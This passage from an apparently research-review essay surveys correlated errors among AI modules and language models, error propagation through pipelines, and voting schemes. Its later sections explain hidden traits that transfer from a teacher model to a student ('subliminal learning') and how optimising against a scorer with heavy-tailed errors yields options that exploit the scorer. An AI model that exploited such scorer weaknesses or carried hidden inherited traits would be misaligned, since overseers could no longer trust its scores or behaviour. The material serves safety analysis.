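Eckhardt and Lee write θ(x) for the proportion of all the programs people might have written that would fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random:

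probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. Independent errors would give only the first term. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Modules trained separately, with no signal passing between them, may therefore still fail together on difficult inputs, such as those at dusk.

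Designers therefore have to measure independence, which may be impossible for very reliable parts. If two modules fail independently, each on one input in a million, they fail together on one input in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for programs that have to be this reliable.

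### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models now make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They used 23 models from several companies and had each one write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

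Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if their failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 understates how strongly the failures were related, because about three quarters of the expected 115 are chance overlaps with one very faulty program that failed more than 10,000 times. That program was not among the 13 written in Pascal, where two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7.

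Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, the second circle can be enormous, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

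Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the one faulty program caused more than half of all failures, and two sound partners will always outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but much less well against the mistake that programs shared. Twenty-seven programs never failed, including all 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests.

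That experiment covers a single specification, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 language models, most of them small or old by late 2026. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and this rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. The edge-case result is a bad sign for safety, which often depends on how systems handle unusual inputs.

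### When two models are both wrong

Modules that interpret pictures or text don't follow explicit rules as programs do, so evidence from question answering may be closer to the modular proposal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public collections, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

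In the smaller collection, each question has three wrong answers, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In the larger collection, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, because if one wrong answer is much more plausible than the others, two models with nothing else in common will both tend to pick it. Their errors then still have a shared cause, but it is in the question rather than the models.

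This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. The difference may explain why studies seem to disagree about whether better models are more diverse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. Both findings can be true if strong models fail together less often but give the same wrong answer when they do.

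When one module checks another, the greater danger is that they agree on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones.

### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and rose to 0.78 when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

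The correlation of 0.77 is less alarming than it looks, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If two forecasters independently picked random probabilities for a series of coin tosses, centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. So we can't tell from the 0.77 figure how far the three models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in other research, but that comparison is fair only if those researchers calculated errors in the same way.

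All three models in the study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

### Why more copies don't help

The most informative measurements come from estimation questions, which ask for quantities that people can only work out roughly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. With so many repeats, the researchers could separate each error into three parts:

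error = overall bias of the model + extra error on this question + scatter of this run

Errors here are measured in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2. Suppose a model's answers to one question average 100 times too high, and single runs scatter around that average by a factor of three. Averaging thirty runs will remove most of the scatter, but the result will still be about 100 times too high.

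In a typical model, the error that all runs shared on each question made up 91% of the variance, and variation between runs made up the other 9%. That variation was almost uncorrelated across runs of the same model, as independence requires, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. This is the structure Eckhardt and Lee described. Runs err independently on any one question, but their errors are correlated across many questions because they share each question's error.

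If A is the variance of the question errors and B the variance of the scatter, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of:

(overall bias)² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Thirty copies reduced the typical size of the error by 1.7% in the median model. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question. Thirty runs of one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent runs.

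Switching to other models helped only a little, because much of the question error is common to all of them. Across questions, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83. Some of that correlation comes from a few extreme questions, and some arises because all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After correcting for both, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. These corrections also remove most of the artefact that affects the forecasting study. One answer from each of thirty such models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers.

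These were small models answering hard questions, and their answers were within about a factor of three of the truth only 12 to 34% of the time. Better models will have smaller errors, but the results on agreement give no reason to expect those errors to be less shared.

If Barnes's general imitator systematically misinterprets dusk pictures, running it separately for wheels, windows and bodies may let random errors cancel, but it won't remove the systematic error.

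### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause of correlated errors, since most large language models learn from much the same public text. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would also produce the pattern they found. They could largely rule out the answer key, because removing the 5.5% of questions their audit flagged changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

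A shared base model also matters, but its effect is modest. In the larger collection that Kim and colleagues studied, models from different companies and with different architectures agreed on wrong answers about 40% of the time. Agreement was about 8 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and about 7 points higher for models from the same company. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra correlation between models of the same family.

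Buyers may not know what their models have in common. In the smaller collection, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A designer who compared the two models' answers to catch errors would have missed almost all the errors they shared.

Shared specifications and labels are a third cause, and a modular design could easily introduce them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that gave programmers three specifications, each in a different notation, to keep their errors independent. One person had written all three, so that person's misunderstandings could have appeared in each. The same could happen if one team wrote the labelling rules for every module. Labelling errors are also harder to notice than errors caused by dusk, because the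 same people usually label the test pictures. If they all outline wheels without the tyre, a module that leaves out the tyre is scored as correct.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

A module that learns from another model's answers learns that model's visible mistakes, and it may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who prompted a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes named the cat, although its training data never mentioned cats.

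Cloud and colleagues found that this "subliminal learning" largely required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

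*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's obsession shifts its internal data in a particular direction, which leaves slight traces in the numbers it writes. A student of the same kind can predict those numbers better by shifting its own data the same way, so training pushes it towards the obsession. In another kind of model, the corresponding shift improves predictions less reliably.

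A newly initialized module starts from random weights, so it shares none with its teacher. This should prevent some traits from transferring, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives an example involving a skill rather than a preference. The researchers taught a model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then trained students on its responses to 11,000 filtered prompts. In the more successful of two set-ups, a student with the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy, while a control student stayed at about 27%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

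This is only partial evidence about fresh modules, because Nemotron had already learned much from its own data. Traits can also transfer between models with different starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in both directions between two Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have had the same starting weights. Transfer also occurred when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each token, and in that case pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. A list of probabilities contains much more information than a plain label, so designers who worry about hidden traits have a reason to train modules on labels instead.

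Fresh weights protect better against behavior that never appears in the training examples, such as the response to a dealer's logo. A module that began as a copy of the old network would have that behavior from the start. But if one language model supplies the answers for every module, all the modules will learn its ordinary mistakes, even if they start with fresh weights.

### Modules with different jobs

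A defender of the modular proposal can object that all of these studies compare systems doing the same job. A wheel module and a window module have different outputs and labels, so the window module can't mistake a hubcap for a wheel, and the wheel module can't mistake a puddle for a window.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's argument, by Littlewood and Miller, that gives this objection some support. It allows each program its own difficulty function, because developers who use different methods may struggle with different inputs. The probability that both programs fail is then:

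(average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two modules can fail together less often than independent modules would. Suppose a camera module fails only on half of dusk scenes, and a radar module fails only on half of scenes with metal fences. If each kind makes up a tenth of all scenes and the two kinds never overlap, the modules never fail together, whereas independent modules with the same failure rates would both fail on 0.25% of scenes. Engineers call the use of such different sensors functional diversity. Aircraft, for example, carry instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles.

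Giving modules different jobs makes their errors more independent only if different inputs are hard for each job. Dusk, rain and a dirty lens make both wheels and windows harder to see, so a wheel detector and a window detector can fail on the same image. Likewise, some of the 1986 programs failed together because certain inputs happened to trigger apparently unrelated faults in each.

There is little direct evidence on modules with different jobs, and the results mentioned so far are mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues' separately trained transcoders raised the loss roughly as uncorrelated errors would, but Gurnee's autoencoder errors tended to be unusually harmful on the same tokens at different layers. Neither study was designed to measure how often modules with different jobs fail together.

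In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether AI safety techniques fail independently. These techniques can differ from each other far more than wheel and window modules do. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques, including an unexpectedly fast jump in AI abilities and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. The analysis is theoretical and contains no measured failure rates, but it shows how methods that work in different ways can fail under the same conditions.

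### What makes errors less correlated

Nogueira and colleagues compared several ways of diversifying programs. They calculated how much a vote among five programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and then what share of that improvement real votes achieved.

| What varies | All five the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
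| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt barely helped, but even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Groups from a single model were more reliable in absolute terms (0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups), probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the entry tests. Replacing a good model with a worse one for the sake of diversity can easily reduce reliability more than the added diversity improves it.

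Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same trade-off in estimation. Grouping different models of similar accuracy gave errors 6.6% smaller than grouping each model with copies of itself. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a group made up only of the best model. Making the models' answers more random changed the error by at most about 1%. Three rounds of discussion between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but did not change their shared error, so their greater agreement did not mean they were more accurate.

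Designers can also choose models by how their errors overlap. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best group consists of the most accurate models. If they aren't, adding a weaker model can help more than adding another strong one. Their method adds models one at a time, each time picking the one that contributes the most new information about the right answer. On two sets of questions and one of film reviews, it consistently did better than standard ways of choosing a group of the same size. But it needs examples with known answers, and these have to resemble the cases that matter, since testing on daylight pictures won't show which modules fail together at dusk.

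Slightly changing the input may avoid a failure even when switching to another developer's program doesn't. Littlewood and colleagues report that Ammann and Knight took the programs from the 1986 experiment, found inputs that made them fail, and ran them again on slightly altered versions of those inputs. Depending on the fault, the failure came back between 0 and 99% of the time. A car detector could use this approach by checking several video frames in a row. If a reflection hides a wheel in one frame, the wheel may be visible in the next. At dusk, however, every frame will be dark, so the designers would need a module that doesn't depend on daylight, such as one that uses radar.

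## How do module errors travel through working systems?

When engineers connect separately trained models, one model's error becomes part of another's input, and the harm depends on what the second model does with that input. Most of the evidence comes from driving software and chains of language-model steps. Few studies have followed errors through a complete system. *Predicting Error Propagation in Autonomous Ground Vehicle Subsystems* notes that earlier work on vehicles had mostly looked at single stages, such as image processing.

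### When a better module makes a worse system

Suppose a car park barrier should open for cars but not for motorcycles. The wheel module should detect anything with wheels but misses motorcycles. The body module should detect only car bodies but misclassifies motorcycles as cars. The final module opens the barrier only when both modules detect something, so the two errors cancel and motorcycles stay out.

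Engineers then improve the wheel module until it makes no mistakes. Motorcycles now get a "yes" from both modules, so the barrier opens for them. Retraining the final module doesn't help, because it receives the same two answers for cars and motorcycles.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. A model gets better on its own test, but a model that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining. They divide the final module's error, beyond the lowest error that any system could reach, into three parts:

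extra error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error remains even with the best possible final module, because the reports that module receives lack information it needs. Approximation error arises when the final module is too simple to make the best use of those reports. Estimation error arises when the final module could make good use of them but has too few training examples to learn how.

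Suppose these parts of a car detector's error are 3, 1 and 1 percentage points. A new wheel module gives more detailed reports and lowers the upstream error to 2 points. But the car module needs more examples to learn what the details mean, so its estimation error rises to 3 points. The total error rises from 5 points to 6, even though the reports are better.

When two modules feed a third, part of the upstream error depends on how well the two are matched. In the car park, the faulty body module was ideally matched to the old wheel module but poorly matched to the new one. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which a module becomes more accurate but starts to produce exactly the same outputs as its neighbour, so the final module loses the extra information that the old version supplied.

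They tested the idea on a system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. The first module estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula turns disparities into distances, and two separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced a disparity module whose average error was 1.28 with one whose average error was 1.21, and retrained the detectors. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

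| Detector | Old module | Better module | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, second design | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The distance formula explains the result for cars. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger distance error for far objects. The gain therefore grows with distance. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and underestimating it by 1 puts the object about 0.26 metres too far away. At 40 metres the disparity is 10, and the same mistake puts the object 4.4 metres too far away. The new module was better within 20 metres and worse beyond that, and most cars in the pictures were far away.

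The pedestrian result has a different cause. Wu and colleagues scored the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new module was more accurate, but had trained them on pedestrians at all distances. The new module's data on distant pedestrians was noisier, which probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they were trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new module improved both designs, by 3.7 and 2.0 points.

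This is one comparison, on one collection of road scenes, with models that are now old. The drop for cars is only about a point, and the last column of the table shows that a perfect disparity module would help greatly. So improving a module usually improves the whole system, but a better score on the module's own test doesn't guarantee that. Later work by Verghese and colleagues on concept bottlenecks suggests the same, although they corrected concepts without retraining the final module.

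*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) had described the same difficulty in a working system that captioned photographs. One component listed words that might apply to the picture, another built sentences from them, and a third chose the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had people judge the captions. This is much like the first experiment Barnes proposed, with human judgement replacing a component. Errors could grow or disappear as they passed through the system, so a component's error rate was a poor guide to which repair would help most.

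Wu and colleagues blame such entanglement partly on the lack of explicit specifications for trained models. A modular system of the kind Barnes describes would have those specifications. But the disparity module had a clear job and a clear test, and the test gave too little weight to the errors that mattered for finding cars. To write a better test, its designers would have needed to know how the car detector handles distant objects.

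### A wrong label on the way to the brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo, with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's records to reconstruct what the system did.

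The system first detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined a likely goal, such as continuing along a traffic lane, and the system predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. Finally, it planned the vehicle's own movements around the predicted paths.

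Two rules in this design turned out to matter. The system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, and it treated "other" objects as stationary because it had no goal to assign to them.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
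| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the vehicle, travelling at 44 mph, could have stopped in about 2.1 seconds. But the system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily sideways towards the vehicle's lane. It also assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the system to predict her path from her movement.

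At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this was no longer possible and that a collision was imminent. Its braking rules then made things worse, because they delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms and expected the operator to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if the collision was still avoidable, and otherwise sound an alert and slow down gradually. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

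This system failed to meet at least three of the four conditions for graceful degradation. The gain was high, because changing one word in the label could turn a moving object into a stationary one. The braking rule had a sharp threshold that worked in the wrong direction, since a danger just below the limit led to immediate braking, while a slightly greater danger led to no braking for one second. Harm also didn't grow smoothly with the error, because a mistaken path did no damage until it left too little room to stop.

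The remaining condition, that errors have no shared bias and little correlation, mattered little here. One stage produced a run of wrong labels, and the later stages responded to them as their designers had intended. Testing each stage against its specification would therefore have exposed the wrong labels, but not the rules that made them so dangerous. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

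Backups outside the driving system failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that rarely fails. A human backup may therefore become less reliable as the system improves, which is a reason not to multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

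The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the two systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

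The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as factors that contributed to the crash, and attributes all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. This is a common-cause failure at the level of the company, where protections that look separate on a diagram can all depend on the same people's decisions.

After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It phased out the one-second delay, let the system brake hard even if this would only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's braking switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But most of these changes would reduce the harm from wrong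 labels without making them less frequent.

### Estimating how errors spread

A crash report can follow one chain of errors in detail, but it can't tell designers how often an error in one stage causes another. Statistical models try to estimate this from records of when each stage fails. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled how often an object detector misses something as:

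rate at time t = λ₀ + Σ Mω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the detector's own steady error rate, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier error in the camera images. Each image error causes an average of M extra missed detections, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. If M is 0.3, ten bad images cause about three extra misses.

The researchers degraded the images in a driving simulator in three ways and predicted how many detections the system would miss next. Their model accounted for the spread of image errors, which reduced the prediction error by 15.3% for distorted images, 53.5% for noisy ones and 34.2% for damaged ones, compared with a model that ignored image errors.

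In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the model to stages with several modules side by side. In their simulated vehicle, one module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in lidar data, and a third combines the results to locate each object. The researchers injected errors into both detectors at rates based on earlier studies of bad weather. In rain, for example, the camera detector failed with probability 0.55 and the lidar detector with probability 0.50.

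They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. In constant weather, it did about as well as standard models that ignore how errors spread. When bad weather came and went, it did much better. A steady average predicts errors reasonably well while conditions stay the same, but it misses the bursts that matter most for safety.

Pan and colleagues publish estimates of how strongly errors spread only for artificial data with known answers, not for the simulated vehicle. They set the last module's own error rate at 0.5 per unit of time. Two earlier modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each of those errors triggered an average of 0.3 errors in the last module. The last module's total rate is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the earlier modules trigger about a fifth of its errors. The usual fitting method came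 close to the true values, estimating about 0.48 for the module's own rate and 0.29 for the triggered errors.

To reduce computation, the researchers also tried cutting the record into shorter pieces and ignoring any influence between them. With 500 pieces, the estimate of triggered errors fell to 0.25 and the estimate of the module's own error rate rose to 0.53. Studying module failures in short, separate tests carries the same risk of blaming a module for errors it inherited.

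The model treats the two detectors' errors as independent once the weather is known. The simulation can't test this assumption, because the researchers' own code determined when each detector would fail. Even if the assumption holds, changing weather makes the two detectors fail together more often than independent ones would, just as dusk did for the two wheel detectors.

### Chains of language-model steps

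AI agents pass text and data between language models, tools and ordinary programs, and many of their failures happen at these interfaces. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root cause was data in the wrong form for the component receiving it, which accounted for 28.0% of the faults. Changes in outside software that the projects relied on caused another 21.9%. Weak error handling often hid where a fault had started.

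These faults come from bug reports and repairs, so the sample probably overrepresents problems that people noticed and could fix. It may leave out cases where a model passes on a wrong answer in the right format. In a survey of 145 developers by Shah and colleagues, some suggested adding errors of meaning and coordination failures between agents to the list.

Errors of meaning can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) showed this with a task that needs no planning. A model receives a list of words with a number for each, then repeatedly looks up words and adds their numbers to a running total. The researchers edited the record of earlier steps to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at the next step. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length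 before answering largely avoided it. Since most leading models now reason this way, the result applies mainly to cheaper models that answer directly.

This violates von Neumann's assumption that a part fails at a constant rate whatever its history, which he himself called unrealistic. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps until its first mistake, and at 5% of steps after that. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Its chance of a perfect run is 37% either way, so a test that counts only perfect runs would miss the increase.

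Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with several ways of organizing a group. By its measure, agents that worked in parallel without communicating amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a group with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. These figures depend heavily on the tasks and models, but the ordering makes sense because a coordinator can catch mistakes that would otherwise reach the final answer.

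### A million steps without a mistake

A long chain can still work if something removes the errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

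A model that is right 99.8% of the time at each step has only a 14% chance of getting through the first 1,000 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of finishing. The researchers got a small language model to complete every move correctly, using three measures:

- **Fine division:** each call to the model handles a single move. The model sees the current position, the previous move and the strategy, but not the long record of earlier steps, so it can't pick up bad habits from old mistakes.
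- **Voting:** the program asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The researchers used k = 3.
- **Filtering:** the program throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs that the model has become confused.

If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, then the right answer wins the vote with probability:

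pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.998 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about eight times in a billion, which leaves a 99% chance of a perfect run over a million moves. Longer tasks need only slightly larger margins. With k = 4, the chance of a perfect run over a billion moves would still be about 98%. In the terms used for von Neumann's machines, voting restores a clean signal after every step, so errors do not accumulate.

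The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short description captures the whole position, the strategy determines exactly one right move from it, and a program can easily tell whether two answers are the same. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Few tasks divide so neatly into steps. Two good paragraphs of a legal argument, for example, may have no words in common, and a program that counts identical answers couldn't tell that they agree.

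Voting also works only if the samples give the right answer more often than they repeat any one mistake. Suppose that in one position the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong move. With k = 3, the wrong move wins the vote 77% of the time, and raising k to 10 increases that to 98%. One such position among a million would probably ruin the run, even if average accuracy were excellent.

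On the estimation questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, most of a model's error was the same in every sample, so repeated votes would mostly confirm it. Similarly, if the strategy given to the model had contained a wrong rule, every sample would have had reason to follow it, and the system could have agreed on the wrong move at every step where the rule applied.

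## What happens when one module searches for options another module rates highly?

The modules described so far mostly process whatever the camera, the user or the previous step gives them. A planner instead generates many options, has another module score each one, and takes the option with the highest score. It is more likely to choose an option whose score is too high, so scoring errors that hardly matter on typical inputs can determine what the system does.

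In Drexler's system for engineering design, one module could search for designs that another rates highly. Suppose the first module generates 1,000 designs for a steel bracket and the second, the scorer, estimates how much stronger or weaker than usual each one is. In fact the designs are all equally strong, so each has a true value of zero. The scorer's errors are independent across designs and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 on average, but the true value of the design that received it is zero.

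Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect, in which the highest-scoring option tends to be overrated, in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options each have a true value of zero and the scoring errors are standard normal, the winner scores 0.85 on average. With a million such options, it would score about 4.9. Tests on randomly chosen options wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scorer is right on average.

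The curse affects safety when a high score triggers an action. Suppose a factory makes any bracket that scores above 3. An ordinary design would pass by mistake about once in 740 times, but among 1,000 ordinary designs, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. This can happen even if the planner has no aims of its own and only picks the highest score.

Choosing by score can still be worthwhile. If the true values also follow a normal distribution around zero, then on average:

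true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If true values and scoring errors both have a variance of 1, a design's true value is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 designs then has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking scores in this way before relying on them. This corrects the designers' expectations, but if every score is equally reliable, the same design still ranks first.

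### Light and heavy tails

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, and other distributions can give a very different result, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats a score as the sum of an option's true value and an error, and considers how often the error is extremely large.

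An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal errors have a light tail, and an error above 6 standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one above 3. With a heavy tail where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, an error above 2x is only eight times rarer than one above x.

Suppose a design scores 100 and its true value is either 0 or 2. The error is then either 100 or 98. With the heavy tail, an error of 98 is only about 8% more likely than one of 100, so the score is almost no help in deciding between the two values. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 98 is about 10⁸⁶ times more likely, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the true value is 2.

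Kwa and colleagues prove two results about a planner that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. Both assume that the score's error is independent of the option's true value.

- **Light tail:** if the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and true values have a finite average but no upper limit, then raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit.
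- **Heavy tail:** if true values have a finite average and a much lighter tail than the errors, then raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of all options. (The errors must also meet a condition slightly stricter than having a heavy tail.)

They prove similar results about training a language model to write answers that a scorer rates highly. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, which is meant to keep the model close to behavior the scorer can rate accurately. But if scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score, some model can reach it with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

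For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A new model behaves like the original, except that one in 100,000 of its answers scores above a million. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. If true values have a light tail, a divergence this small can barely change their average. This result doesn't require independence, but it proves only that such models exist, not that training would find one. If errors and true values are independent and both have light tails, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

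"Catastrophic" here means that the search gains nothing. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains that the term is modeled on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill but doesn't become much worse than chance. When errors are independent of true value, a planner that selects for extreme scores ends up with an option about as good as one picked at random. That is a performance failure if the options are holiday itineraries, but it could be a safety failure if they are untested drugs, and the chosen drug's excellent score would give later modules no reason to reject it.

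### When the worst options are the hardest to score

The theorems require independence between the scorer's error and the option's true value, not between the errors of different modules. Even if a wheel module and a window module fail together no more often than by chance, a planner could still exploit a scorer whose reliability varies between options.

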